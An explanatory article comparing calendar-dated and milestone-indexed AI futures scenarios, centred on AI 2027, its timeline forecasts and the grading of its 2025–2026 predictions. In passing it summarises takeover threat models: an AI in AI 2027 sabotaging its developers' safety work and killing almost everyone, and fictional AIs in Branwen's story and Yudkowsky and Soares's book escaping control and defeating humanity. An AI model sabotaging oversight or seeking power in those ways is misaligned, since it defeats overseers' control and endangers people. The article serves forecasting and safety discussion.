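# Calendar dates or milestones: two ways to tell time in AI futures scenarios

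## What does it mean to date a scenario by the calendar or by a milestone?

A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold, including how people, companies and governments react. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence write scenarios because a list of separate predictions leaves out how one development leads to the next. Authors have settled on two ways to place the events in time. A calendar-dated scenario puts a month or a year on each event. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses headings such as "Mid 2025" and "Late 2025" and has superhuman AI arrive in 2027. A milestone-indexed scenario picks one event, such as the arrival of AI that can do AI research, and leaves its date open. This event is the starting milestone, and the scenario places everything else by its order or by how long after the milestone it comes.

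A forecast differs from a scenario, though the same people often produce both. A forecaster attaches a probability to a claim that will turn out true or false, such as a 50% chance that a certain kind of AI will exist by the end of 2030. A scenario follows a single path through many such claims, and each added detail makes the whole less likely. If a story has ten developments, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to be concrete and quantitative "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures", and they still gave predictive accuracy as their goal. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, instead gave priority to the scenarios most relevant for policymaking and offered them as a tool for decision-makers. A scenario therefore need not be what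 its author thinks most likely, and a reader usually cannot tell from the story alone whether it is.

### Milestones, intervals and takeoff

A milestone is a named event that marks a stage of progress. Its arrival date is the calendar date on which AI reaches it, and an interval is the time between two milestones. These dates and intervals are of little use unless people agree on what counts as reaching a milestone, so forecasters have tried to write tests. The most common definitions in this debate come from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI and which published *AI 2027*.

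The milestone that sets off the fast part of *AI 2027* is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, only faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) specifies that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times faster than the company's top coder.

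The group has since moved to a milestone with a lower bar, the automated coder. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project defined this as the point when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The formal test, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compares a project that has AI coders and no human ones with a project that has human coders and no AI. The milestone is reached if the AI coders, running on 5% of the project's computing power, keep up with the humans, and they do not have to be 30 times faster.

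The other two milestones concern general ability. TED-AI, short for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, an AI placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare would have to be able to fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a gap between the AI and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. These tests are hypothetical, since nobody can bring a future system into the present, but they clarify what a forecaster means by a date.

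Takeoff is the passage from AI that automates coding or AI research to AI far beyond human ability. Forecasters separate it from "timelines", their word for the wait before takeoff begins, but they disagree about where it starts. Kokotajlo and Lifland count from the superhuman coder. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counts from one milestone later, the superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December, so takeoff lasts nine months by the first definition and four by the second.

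### The relation between the two clocks

Let M be the arrival date of the starting milestone, d_k the interval from that milestone to event k, and t_k the calendar date of event k. Then:

t_k = M + d_k

A calendar-dated scenario gives the date of each event, t_k. A milestone-indexed scenario gives the time from the milestone to each event, d_k ("eight months later"), or only the order of the events, and leaves the date of the milestone, M, unspecified. Readers can turn any stated intervals into dates by choosing a value for M.

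The difference matters because people can be far more uncertain about when a milestone will occur than about how long after it a later event will follow, or vice versa. In an invented example, an author expects the milestone in 2032 and a later event two years after it, in 2034. Her uncertainty has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance between the outcome and the average) of 4 years for the milestone's date and 1 year for the interval. If the two are independent, which they may not be, their variances add to 4² + 1² = 17, so the standard deviation for the later event's calendar date is √17, or about 4.1 years. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the 80% range for that date runs from late 2028 to early 2039, while the range for the interval runs from about eight months to a little over three years.

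Sixteen seventeenths of the variance in her date comes from M. Even perfect knowledge of the interval would only reduce the standard deviation from 4.1 years to 4.0, so a reader who saw only the calendar date could hardly tell how much she knew about what follows the milestone. Counting from the milestone removes the 4-year uncertainty in M. An author who has thought hard about how takeoff would go, but has little idea when it will start, can then describe the takeoff without committing to a start date. If the starting milestone comes three years late and the intervals hold, every later event also comes three years late, so a single error can make many dates in a calendar-dated scenario look wrong.

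The author gives up any statement about M, so "two years after" doesn't help an official decide whether a new agency must be running by 2029 or can wait until 2040.

M is also hard to fill in afterwards. METR found that changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do gets easier than the last. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and that his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August 2026 the group had added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar answers,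 which the group found somewhat encouraging, but it still described itself as very uncertain.

The invented numbers flatter the milestone clock in one respect, because they assume that the interval is much better known than the arrival date. For a short step that may be right. For the whole of takeoff it is doubtful. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland took the superhuman coder's arrival in March 2027 as given and forecast only what came after it, which amounts to fixing M and estimating d_k:

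| Milestone | Date in the story (race ending) | Interval after the superhuman coder in the story | Median forecast, given a coder in March 2027 | 80% range of that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 5 months | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than the best human) | November 2027 | 8 months | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
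| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 9 months | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The range for the first step spans one year, while the range for superintelligence runs from three months to more than seventy years after the automated coder. Part of that long tail comes from an assumption that the computing power used for training stays fixed, but considerable uncertainty remained when the AI Futures Project dropped the assumption in its December 2025 model. Lifland then gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. Dating by milestone is therefore most useful for statements about the next step or two. For later steps, the interval may be nearly as hard to guess as the calendar date.

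### Median, modal year and illustration

A year in a scenario can stand for one of three things. It may be the author's median, the year by which the author gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. It may be the modal year, the one the author considers most likely. Or the author may have picked it for illustration, perhaps because an early arrival would be the most dangerous case and is worth working through in detail.

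Forecasts of AI milestones have a long tail of later dates, because a milestone that has not yet arrived cannot arrive in the past but could easily be decades away. Their median and mode therefore generally differ, unlike those of a bell curve. In December 2025 Lifland put the 10th percentile of his forecast at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The 10th percentile is five years before the median, and the 90th is more than fifty years after it.

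The peak of a curve with this shape is well to the left. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord works through one example, Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI as it stood in early 2026. The most likely single year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. If he had built a scenario around his most likely year, he would have given a 73% chance that reality would be slower than the story. This is consistent because each year after 2028 was less likely than 2028, but there were many of them. (By April 2026 his median for TED-AI had moved about a year and a half earlier, which doesn't change the point.) Ord thinks that no single number sums up such a forecast, and that "no idea when it will happen" would mislead people less than "4 years".

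Writing a scenario one step at a time can make its dates even earlier. Suppose two steps lie between today and a milestone, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A writer who always picks the most likely next development gives each step one year and reaches the milestone after two. But there is only a 36% chance that both steps take one year. There is a 48% chance that one step takes one year and the other takes three, so the most likely total is four years, two years longer than in the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* period by period, so they ran some risk of this, but they could also check the story against a separate estimate of when the superhuman coder would arrive, the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*.

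The year in the title of *AI 2027* has been a median, a mode and a fast-case estimate, at different times and for different people. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues began the first draft in January 2024, 2027 was his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost everything, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. The co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median for AGI was by then 2031. To reflect the views of the team as a whole, Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning they thought there was perhaps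 a one in five chance that AI would progress at least that fast.

Two further distinctions matter when comparing forecasts from different years. The AI Futures Project sometimes runs its model once, with every input set to its median, and reports the resulting date. That date can differ a good deal from the median of thousands of simulated runs, for much the same reason that the two most likely steps above did not add up to the most likely total. And since August 2026, the group has made its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. The group could therefore give a median of 2030 on that basis and still expect the milestone to arrive later.

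## What do the two kinds of scenario look like, and how does the clock shape the story?

The choice of clock affects what a story contains as well as how its events are labelled. A story dated by the calendar has to account for every year between the present and the ending, including years in which little happens, while one that counts from a milestone can leave those years out.

### The years before takeoff

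Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) has one chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and so on. He worked forwards because real events unfold that way, whereas most authors choose an ending first and arrange the story to reach it.

The early chapters follow the rise of chatbots. By 2023 the largest AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and excitement is at its height. In 2024 nobody trains a much larger model, companies refine the ones they have, and the excitement begins to fade. In 2025 AI learns to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts, and in 2026 AI assistants become good enough for serious work. Kokotajlo had committed to covering every year, so he had to decide what companies would do with their money between breakthroughs, while an author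 who began with the assistants of 2026 could have skipped the lull of 2024.

Such years are hard to write. Kokotajlo quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted a story that gave the size of the world economy in every year up to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Shlegeris said he couldn't write one except for a ridiculously fast takeoff, which leaves few years to fill. Kokotajlo admitted that he had often kept a development he found implausible because he couldn't think of anything better.

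He meant to continue to the end of the story but stopped at 2026. In a later note, he explained that his median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI had been about 2029, and that AI took over in his unfinished draft of the 2027 chapter. He had found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, and he wanted to publish the rest first. He suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to be at least twenty years away had found the story about right, without noticing how close its last chapter was to an AI takeover.

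*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which *AI 2027* co-author Romeo Dean wrote over three Sundays, takes longer to reach the superhuman coder. Fourteen half-year chapters run from January 2026 to the end of 2032, and the coder arrives in January 2033. Dean fills the chapters with gradual changes, many outside the AI companies. Annual revenue from AI grows from nearly $100 billion to $10 trillion, and US unemployment reaches 10%. China learns to make its own advanced chips and by 2032 has 200 million robots, five times as many as the United States.

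An author who uses calendar dates also has to explain why a milestone comes late. Dean's chapter for the first half of 2030 is titled "Where are the Superhuman Coders?", because coding AI was already so good in 2025 that a reader might expect full automation by 2030. In his account, an extended version of METR's older tests would show AI completing month-long coding tasks 80% of the time. On newer tests that better resemble real work, AI reaches that reliability only on tasks of up to eight hours. Companies in the scenario have struggled to train AI on long, complicated tasks because they have no cheap, automatic way to judge the results. An author who starts at the milestone doesn't have to answer Dean's question, so the reader doesn't learn what obstacles the author thinks had to be overcome.

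Because Dean dated the intermediate steps, he could check them. He had written that by late 2027 China would use its own equipment to mass-produce chips at a level of technology that leading manufacturers reached years ago. He then found questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that seemed to support his rough dates. Experts later persuaded him that China would probably need longer, and he came to consider this part of the story closer to his 30th percentile than his 50th.

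### Months, years and the pace of events

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, divides the rest of 2025 into two chapters and 2026 into three, then moves month by month through 2027. In the race ending, the chapters cover longer periods again, and by 2029 one heading covers a whole year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story from beginning to end, scrapped it and wrote it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how companies and governments might respond.

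The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional US company that uses its AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI, and by January 2027 its newest model can triple the pace. Eli Lifland, another co-author, summarised the rest in August 2026 on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. China steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and is then only a few months behind. OpenBrain's AI automates coding and then research, and staff find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. A committee of executives and officials votes on whether to slow down. In the race ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and its systems turn out to have the goals people intended.

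The chapters cover the shortest periods where Kokotajlo and colleagues were least sure of the timing. They considered their forecast through the end of 2026 much better grounded, because they could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI increasingly speeds up its own development. They thought that year's progress could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so the story's twelve months of progress might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The monthly headings suit the pace of the plot, but they don't mean that Kokotajlo and colleagues knew the month in which each event would happen.

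Dean's story, which splits into a fast and a slow takeoff in January 2033, shows the same effect within a single scenario. In the fast branch, the half-year chapters give way to chapters set in February, April and summer 2033, and AI is superintelligent by the end of that summer. The slow branch keeps to steps of about half a year until early 2035.

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also gives more chapters to crises than to calm periods. Its five scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and in whether one organisation or several control the most advanced systems, and each has two endings. In "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits, and in early 2027 a fictional company called FrontierAI begins a last, enormous training run.

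In one ending, the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, and people gradually get used to the tools they already have. CFG covers mid-2027 to early 2029 in one chapter. In the other ending, the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and outsiders remove its safeguards. A wave of automated hacking follows. This ending lasts only a few months longer, until mid-2029, but it takes up five chapters.

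The calmer version of "Plateau" would be hard to tell on a milestone clock, because a story that counts from the automation of research can't begin if AI never automates research. With calendar dates, an author can describe a future in which the expected breakthrough doesn't arrive, and how companies, investors and governments behave in the meantime.

### Dates in a recommended plan

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out what the group thinks governments should do, so the year in its title is not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030.

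The format is still year by year. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario lets America make only good decisions but requires every other country to behave believably. ITmedia's Japanese trade-press article *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* lists the main stages. The American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models. From 2030 to 2035 they cap AI at the level of top human experts and gradually deploy it, and by 2035 it does about 85% of all work. They spend the next four years on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. From 2040, they loosen the limits if the AI has proved safe.

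These dates depend largely on how long things take after the deal. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why the two countries have limited time. Agreements between rivals tend to break down, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and the AI Futures Project calculated that a secret project using them would need somewhat over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually even a small hidden group could train a dangerous AI. These risks suggest finishing the work within a decade or two, so a deal in 2029 points to a date around 2040.

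The date of superintelligence is looser still. In the story, trusted AI systems take over some powers of government in 2040 and begin an intelligence explosion soon after. Alexander wrote that this timing was "just for narrative flow". If the AI systems needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence would be safe, he thought people should give them that long. The real condition is a milestone, a method of alignment that reliably works for superintelligence. The story gives a year for it because the format required one.

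### Starting at the milestone

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, starts from a milestone and describes the five to ten years after it. The milestone is the arrival of "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run in millions of copies. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he left the year open.

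His central claim is that with powerful AI, biologists could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years. Because he starts at the milestone, he doesn't have to explain how companies build the AI or what happens to jobs and politics before they succeed. But he still has to justify the intervals, and much of the essay is about what would slow down even a very intelligent AI. He expects change over years rather than overnight because experiments on cells and animals take time, useful data may not exist, and new drugs have to go through clinical trials.

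The writer Gwern Branwen used a much shorter timescale in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story set in "20XX". A researcher's routine machine-learning experiment unexpectedly produces an AI that seeks power. Branwen then follows events, sometimes over minutes or hours, and links many of the technical steps to real research. The links help readers judge whether a step is possible, but not when it might happen.

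Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in the middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which escapes the company's control and eventually defeats humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't give the year, and they present the plot as one illustration of how humanity could lose. Like Branwen, they can start when the dangerous AI is almost complete and focus on what it does.

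A scenario can leave out the year and still give durations, though some omit both. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo praised the stories of catastrophe by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, but wanted more detail because they gave no dates, durations or numbers. A reader can check whether the events in such a story follow from one another, but not whether anyone would have time to react. Amodei's essay gives a duration for its main claim, so a biologist can at least ask whether clinical trials would fit into that time.

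### Governments, elections and chips

The United States elects a president every four years whatever happens in AI, so an author whose scenario runs through 2028 or 2032 has to decide how to handle the election. The 2024 chapter of Kokotajlo's 2021 story refers to "Harris' election", which did not happen. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, JD Vance takes office in 2029 and wins again in 2032, when AI is the most important issue of the campaign. Dean works out how Vance might keep the support of both technology companies and voters who fear for their jobs. Vance largely leaves the companies alone but makes it harder for employers to replace people with AI.

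CFG mentions only "a newly elected president", and Plan A has a hypothetical wise president. An author who leaves the president unnamed cannot predict the wrong election winner, but has less reason to ask what the likely winner would do. Amodei wrote about democracies and autocracies in general, which suits a scenario with no fixed date, since nobody knows who will be in power when the milestone is reached.

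A date also makes a scenario's political assumptions easier to dispute. One commenter on the announcement of Plan A objected that the story seems to have political leaders adopt the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The commenter doubted that presidential candidates would see AI and relations with China as a single issue so soon. The objection would be weaker if the story had leaders adopt that view "before takeoff", because they might then have decades to do so.

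A calendar also lets authors work out how much hardware exists when takeoff begins, because companies add chips and power plants every year. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' figures for 2026, AI worldwide draws 38 gigawatts of power at its peak, of which OpenBrain uses 6, and OpenBrain earns $35 billion. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and in mid-2026 its government begins to concentrate it in a national project, with a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear plant.

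In Dean's story, which country wins depends partly on such quantities. The fast branch ends before China can catch up in chips, and a US company reaches superintelligence first. In the slow branch, China has more time. Its chip production grows eightfold from 2031 to early 2034, while production in the Western supply chain grows fourfold. China takes the lead and reaches superintelligence before the United States.

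An author who counts time from a milestone could tell either story but would have to assume how many chips each country has on the first day. Amodei needed a similar assumption. His estimate that millions of copies of powerful AI could run at once matched the expected size of computing clusters by about 2027, so his argument relied on a calendar date even though he left the arrival date open.

The main event of a story is hard to move once the story contains elections, factories and a foreign rival. Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust the computing figures without changing much else, but would have had to rewrite a large part of the story to move takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or to make it twice as fast or slow. The separate forecasts of timelines and takeoff therefore served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, although the takeoff forecast also influenced how far apart they placed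 the milestones.

### Where the deadline comes from

When the committee in *AI 2027* votes, China is only a few months behind, so each month of caution uses up much of the American lead. Lifland said on AXRP that he and his co-authors tried for some time to write a hopeful ending that would still work if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but they could not find one in which the international politics seemed plausible. The deadline depends on the length of the American lead, so it would be just as tight if the story took place in 2045.

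Calendar dates give the reader a deadline. Someone who read *AI 2027* when it came out in April 2025 could see that the superhuman coder was due in less than two years. Branwen's readers learn that a takeover might happen very quickly once it begins, but it could begin next month or in thirty years.

### Why likely months can add up to an unlikely story

Lifland described a problem with writing a story one period at a time. Suppose some startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always writes the likelier outcome will leave it out every month, so the story will contain too few startling events.

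The sum is short. If the months are independent, the chance that no such event happens in 24 months is

0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48

and the chance of at least one is therefore 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, or about 52%. The author has made the likelier choice 24 times and ended up with a two-year story that is slightly less likely than not. The problem grows with the number of things that could happen. With five independent kinds of startling event, each with a 3% chance per month, the chance that two years pass without any of them is only about 2.6%.

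The result also depends on how finely the author divides the calendar. The chance of at least one event of a single kind is about 31% over one year and 52% over two. An author who writes year by year would therefore leave it out too, while an author with the same beliefs who writes in two-year steps would include it, because 52% is more than half. Lifland recognized this difficulty and said that the right choice "depends what abstraction you think at".

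One remedy is to draw events at random each month according to their probabilities. With a 3% monthly chance, a two-year story would contain 0.72 startling events on average, whereas the cautious method gives none. Lifland thought the team had probably sampled too few such events. The drawback, he said, is that critics can then single out one event and call it far-fetched. They will usually be right that this particular event was unlikely, even though it would also have been unlikely for no such event to happen.

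Counting from a milestone only partly avoids the problem. An author who moves through takeoff in small steps can still leave out too much. The scenario skips the months before the milestone, but startling events in those months could change the world in which takeoff begins. If each month has a 3% chance of such an event, the chance of at least one is 52% when the milestone is two years away and 84% when it is five. An author who leaves the arrival date open has to choose a starting world without knowing how many shocks came before it.

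### The same four events on both clocks

An invented sequence shows what each version leaves out:

| Event | Calendar-dated version | Milestone-indexed version |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all the coding at the leading US company | March 2031 | Starting milestone |
| AI does all of the company's research | September 2031 | 6 months after the milestone |
| The United States and China open talks on limiting AI | June 2032 | 15 months after the milestone |
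| Superintelligence arrives | December 2032 | 21 months after the milestone |

The milestone-indexed version drops the year, along with anything readers could infer from it, such as how events line up with US elections. In the calendar-dated version, the talks open five months before a US presidential election, and superintelligence arrives between the election and the inauguration. Either fact could affect what American negotiators offer and whether China trusts them to keep their word.

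The calendar-dated version keeps all the intervals, since a reader can subtract one date from another, but it leaves out the author's reason for each date. The author may have put the talks in June 2032 because governments would need about fifteen months to react to automated coding, or because a president would want a deal before the election. Suppose automated coding arrives three years late, in March 2034. If the reason was reaction time, the talks move to June 2035. If it was the election, the author has to reconsider the date, because the next presidential election isn't until November 2036.

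## How is a dated scenario graded once its dates pass?

Many of the dated claims in *AI 2027* predict quantities, such as a test score or a company's revenue, and reality rarely matches a predicted quantity exactly. If graders only counted hits and misses, a score one point short of the prediction would look as bad as one thirty points short. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland therefore measured how fast real events were progressing compared with their scenario. They counted only developments up to the end of 2025.

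### How a prediction becomes a pace

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the story. At 1, reality is keeping up with the story, and at 0.5 it is moving half as fast. If the real world reaches some level after a time t, and the story reached the same level after a time s, both counted from the story's publication, then:

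pace multiplier = s / t

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October. Counting to the first day of each month, the predicted rise took 59 days and the actual rise took 181, so the multiplier is 59/181, or 0.33. Counting to the end of June instead makes the predicted rise 88 days and the multiplier 0.49. The period is so short that reading "June" a few weeks later raises the grade by about half. Lifland later gave the group's own figure as 0.44.

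For a test score, the grader also has to decide what score the story implies between two dates. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real problems in software projects, the best score was 72% at the start. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The score rose 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, so the multiplier is about 0.19 if the story's score rises in a straight line.

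Measuring a pace only makes sense if the world is following roughly the same path as the story, so Kokotajlo and Lifland check this first. They then estimate the overall pace, which they put at about 0.65 times the story's for 2025, and adjust their expectations. At that pace, the real world covered just under six months of the story in the nine months from April to December, reaching about where the story was in late September 2025. Using the pace to redate later events requires further assumptions.

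### Fifteen predictions and several averages

The AI Futures Project graded 15 quantitative predictions. Their multipliers have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, both well above the headline figure. But seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was growing mostly as predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland grouped the predictions by category, found the mean or median for each category and combined those figures, getting results between 0.58 and 0.66.

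An invented example shows why grouping lowers the result. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power each have a multiplier of 1, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, each have a multiplier of 0.5. The mean of all 15 multipliers is 11/15, or 0.73, but the mean of the five category means is 3/5, or 0.6.

Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred the grouped figure because they are mainly unsure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and they can track capability directly. That is a good reason not to let computing power dominate. But with grouping, one rough guess can count as much as seven other predictions if it has a category to itself. The figures for computing power were also partly guesses. The group thought that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but companies disclose so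 little that it couldn't rule one out.

An average grade can also hide the error that matters most. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quoted Scott Alexander's review of an older forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. That error was large enough to throw off her whole estimate, even though most of her grades would have been good.

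### The results for 2025

| Prediction | Outcome | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 0.19 on a straight line |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October | 0.44 |
| Length of coding tasks on course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | On course by one trajectory, behind by another | 1.04 or 0.66 |
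| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI | Well below the predicted level | 0.17 |

Other forecasters made similar mistakes about benchmarks and revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a 2025 forecasting survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

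Coding tasks have two grades because the AI Futures Project drew a curve wrongly in a published graph. The graph showed how METR's 80% time horizon would grow on the way to a superhuman coder in March 2027. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI completes 80% of the time. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve readers saw and 1.04 times as fast as the corrected curve, which is a central run of the model behind the graph and better represents what the model predicted.

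Graders will have the same difficulty with the end of 2026. The original model's central path reaches a time horizon of about three working weeks by then. In the group's newer model, a path set by hand to match the story's speed reaches about a year. A real horizon of ten weeks would be far ahead of the first figure and far behind the second. Neither figure appears in the story, so the group had to work out afterwards what the story implied.

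The lowest grade is for what the group calls uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. After the scenario came out, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that they had set the scenario's starting uplift too high. They now estimate that AI helped about as much at the end of 2025 as they had once thought it did at the beginning.

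A wrong starting point can badly distort a pace multiplier. Suppose a story has uplift rise from 1.2 to 1.4 over eight months, but it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.23 in that time. The story reaches 1.23 after about five weeks, so the multiplier is only 0.15, even though uplift has risen by 90% of the predicted amount. Steve Newman, who writes about AI, argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and that its low grade deserved more attention than the 65%. Kokotajlo replied that uplift was growing about as fast as the team had expected, but from a lower level. Newman corrected his article, though he was still right that the other measures are weaker evidence of whether AI is beginning to automate its own development.

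### Grades for 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project added a note that the pace was "more like 75%". A fuller review in August put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures used and how they were averaged. Part of the difference from February arises because the August review dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been accurate. Dropping them is reasonable if the aim is to find the current pace, but it means the February and August figures cover different sets of predictions.

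Real changes also affected the grades. A few months after the first grading, Lifland considered valuations roughly on course for the $1 trillion that the story gives for April 2026. Valuations tend to jump when a company raises money, so the grade depends partly on when the grading is done.

The August review also covered the story's first chapters set in 2026. The group thought that the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had matched events very well, but that the mid-2026 chapter was more of a miss. As far as the group could tell, China's government had not merged the country's AI projects or given overwhelming priority to acquiring computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI also lacked the level of security that protects OpenBrain from criminal hackers and disloyal staff. But the story puts Chinese AI about six months behind, and one index put the real gap at about four months.

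The largest error was about public attention to AI. The group's chosen survey showed no increase, but the group thought AI had become much more prominent over the past year and wondered whether it should have picked a different measure. Perhaps it should have, but a prediction is a much weaker test if its author can replace the measure after seeing the result.

### Claims without a number

Kokotajlo and Lifland judged most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. Some of these were easy, as they admitted about a passage on how companies train AI to follow written rules, which was already true when they published it. Other claims were too vague to grade firmly. For example, they had written that companies would update their models "frequently", which one reader took to mean every day or week. Kokotajlo replied that continual updating appears only in the story's chapters for early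 2027.

Even a carefully limited claim can be hard to judge. In the story, no chatbot incident in late 2025 is as extreme as some from 2023 and 2024, and a footnote excludes behaviour that users provoked. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Kokotajlo and Lifland couldn't decide whether this counted, because users had prompted some of the behaviour but not all of it.

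A reader also challenged the grade for the biological weapons prediction. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it was on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their warning levels. The reader pointed out that Anthropic had acted because it could not rule out the danger, which is weaker than finding that the danger exists. Claims about alignment are even harder to grade because, as another reader noted, people can measure a coding score but may not find out that a model was misaligned until something goes wrong.

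Forecasters who write for themselves have the same trouble. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra returned to the qualitative predictions she had made in January. One was that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had decided that AI had already proved this wrong, but when she looked more closely, she found the case more ambiguous.

The AI Futures Project graded its own work, so it had an interest in a good result. It reported both higher and lower averages and used the lower ones for its headline. It also kept the grade of 0.17 for uplift, though Lifland thought this was arguably too harsh. Readers can redo the averages because the project published a spreadsheet of its quantitative grades, but they can't as easily check whether it judged the qualitative claims too generously.

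### What outside graders found

The earliest outside checks came within months of publication. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) appeared in mid-July, about 13% of the way from publication to June 2027, when the story's AI becomes fully self-improving. Less than three months later, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reported that the predictions for August had come true in September, so the story was "late by weeks, not months".

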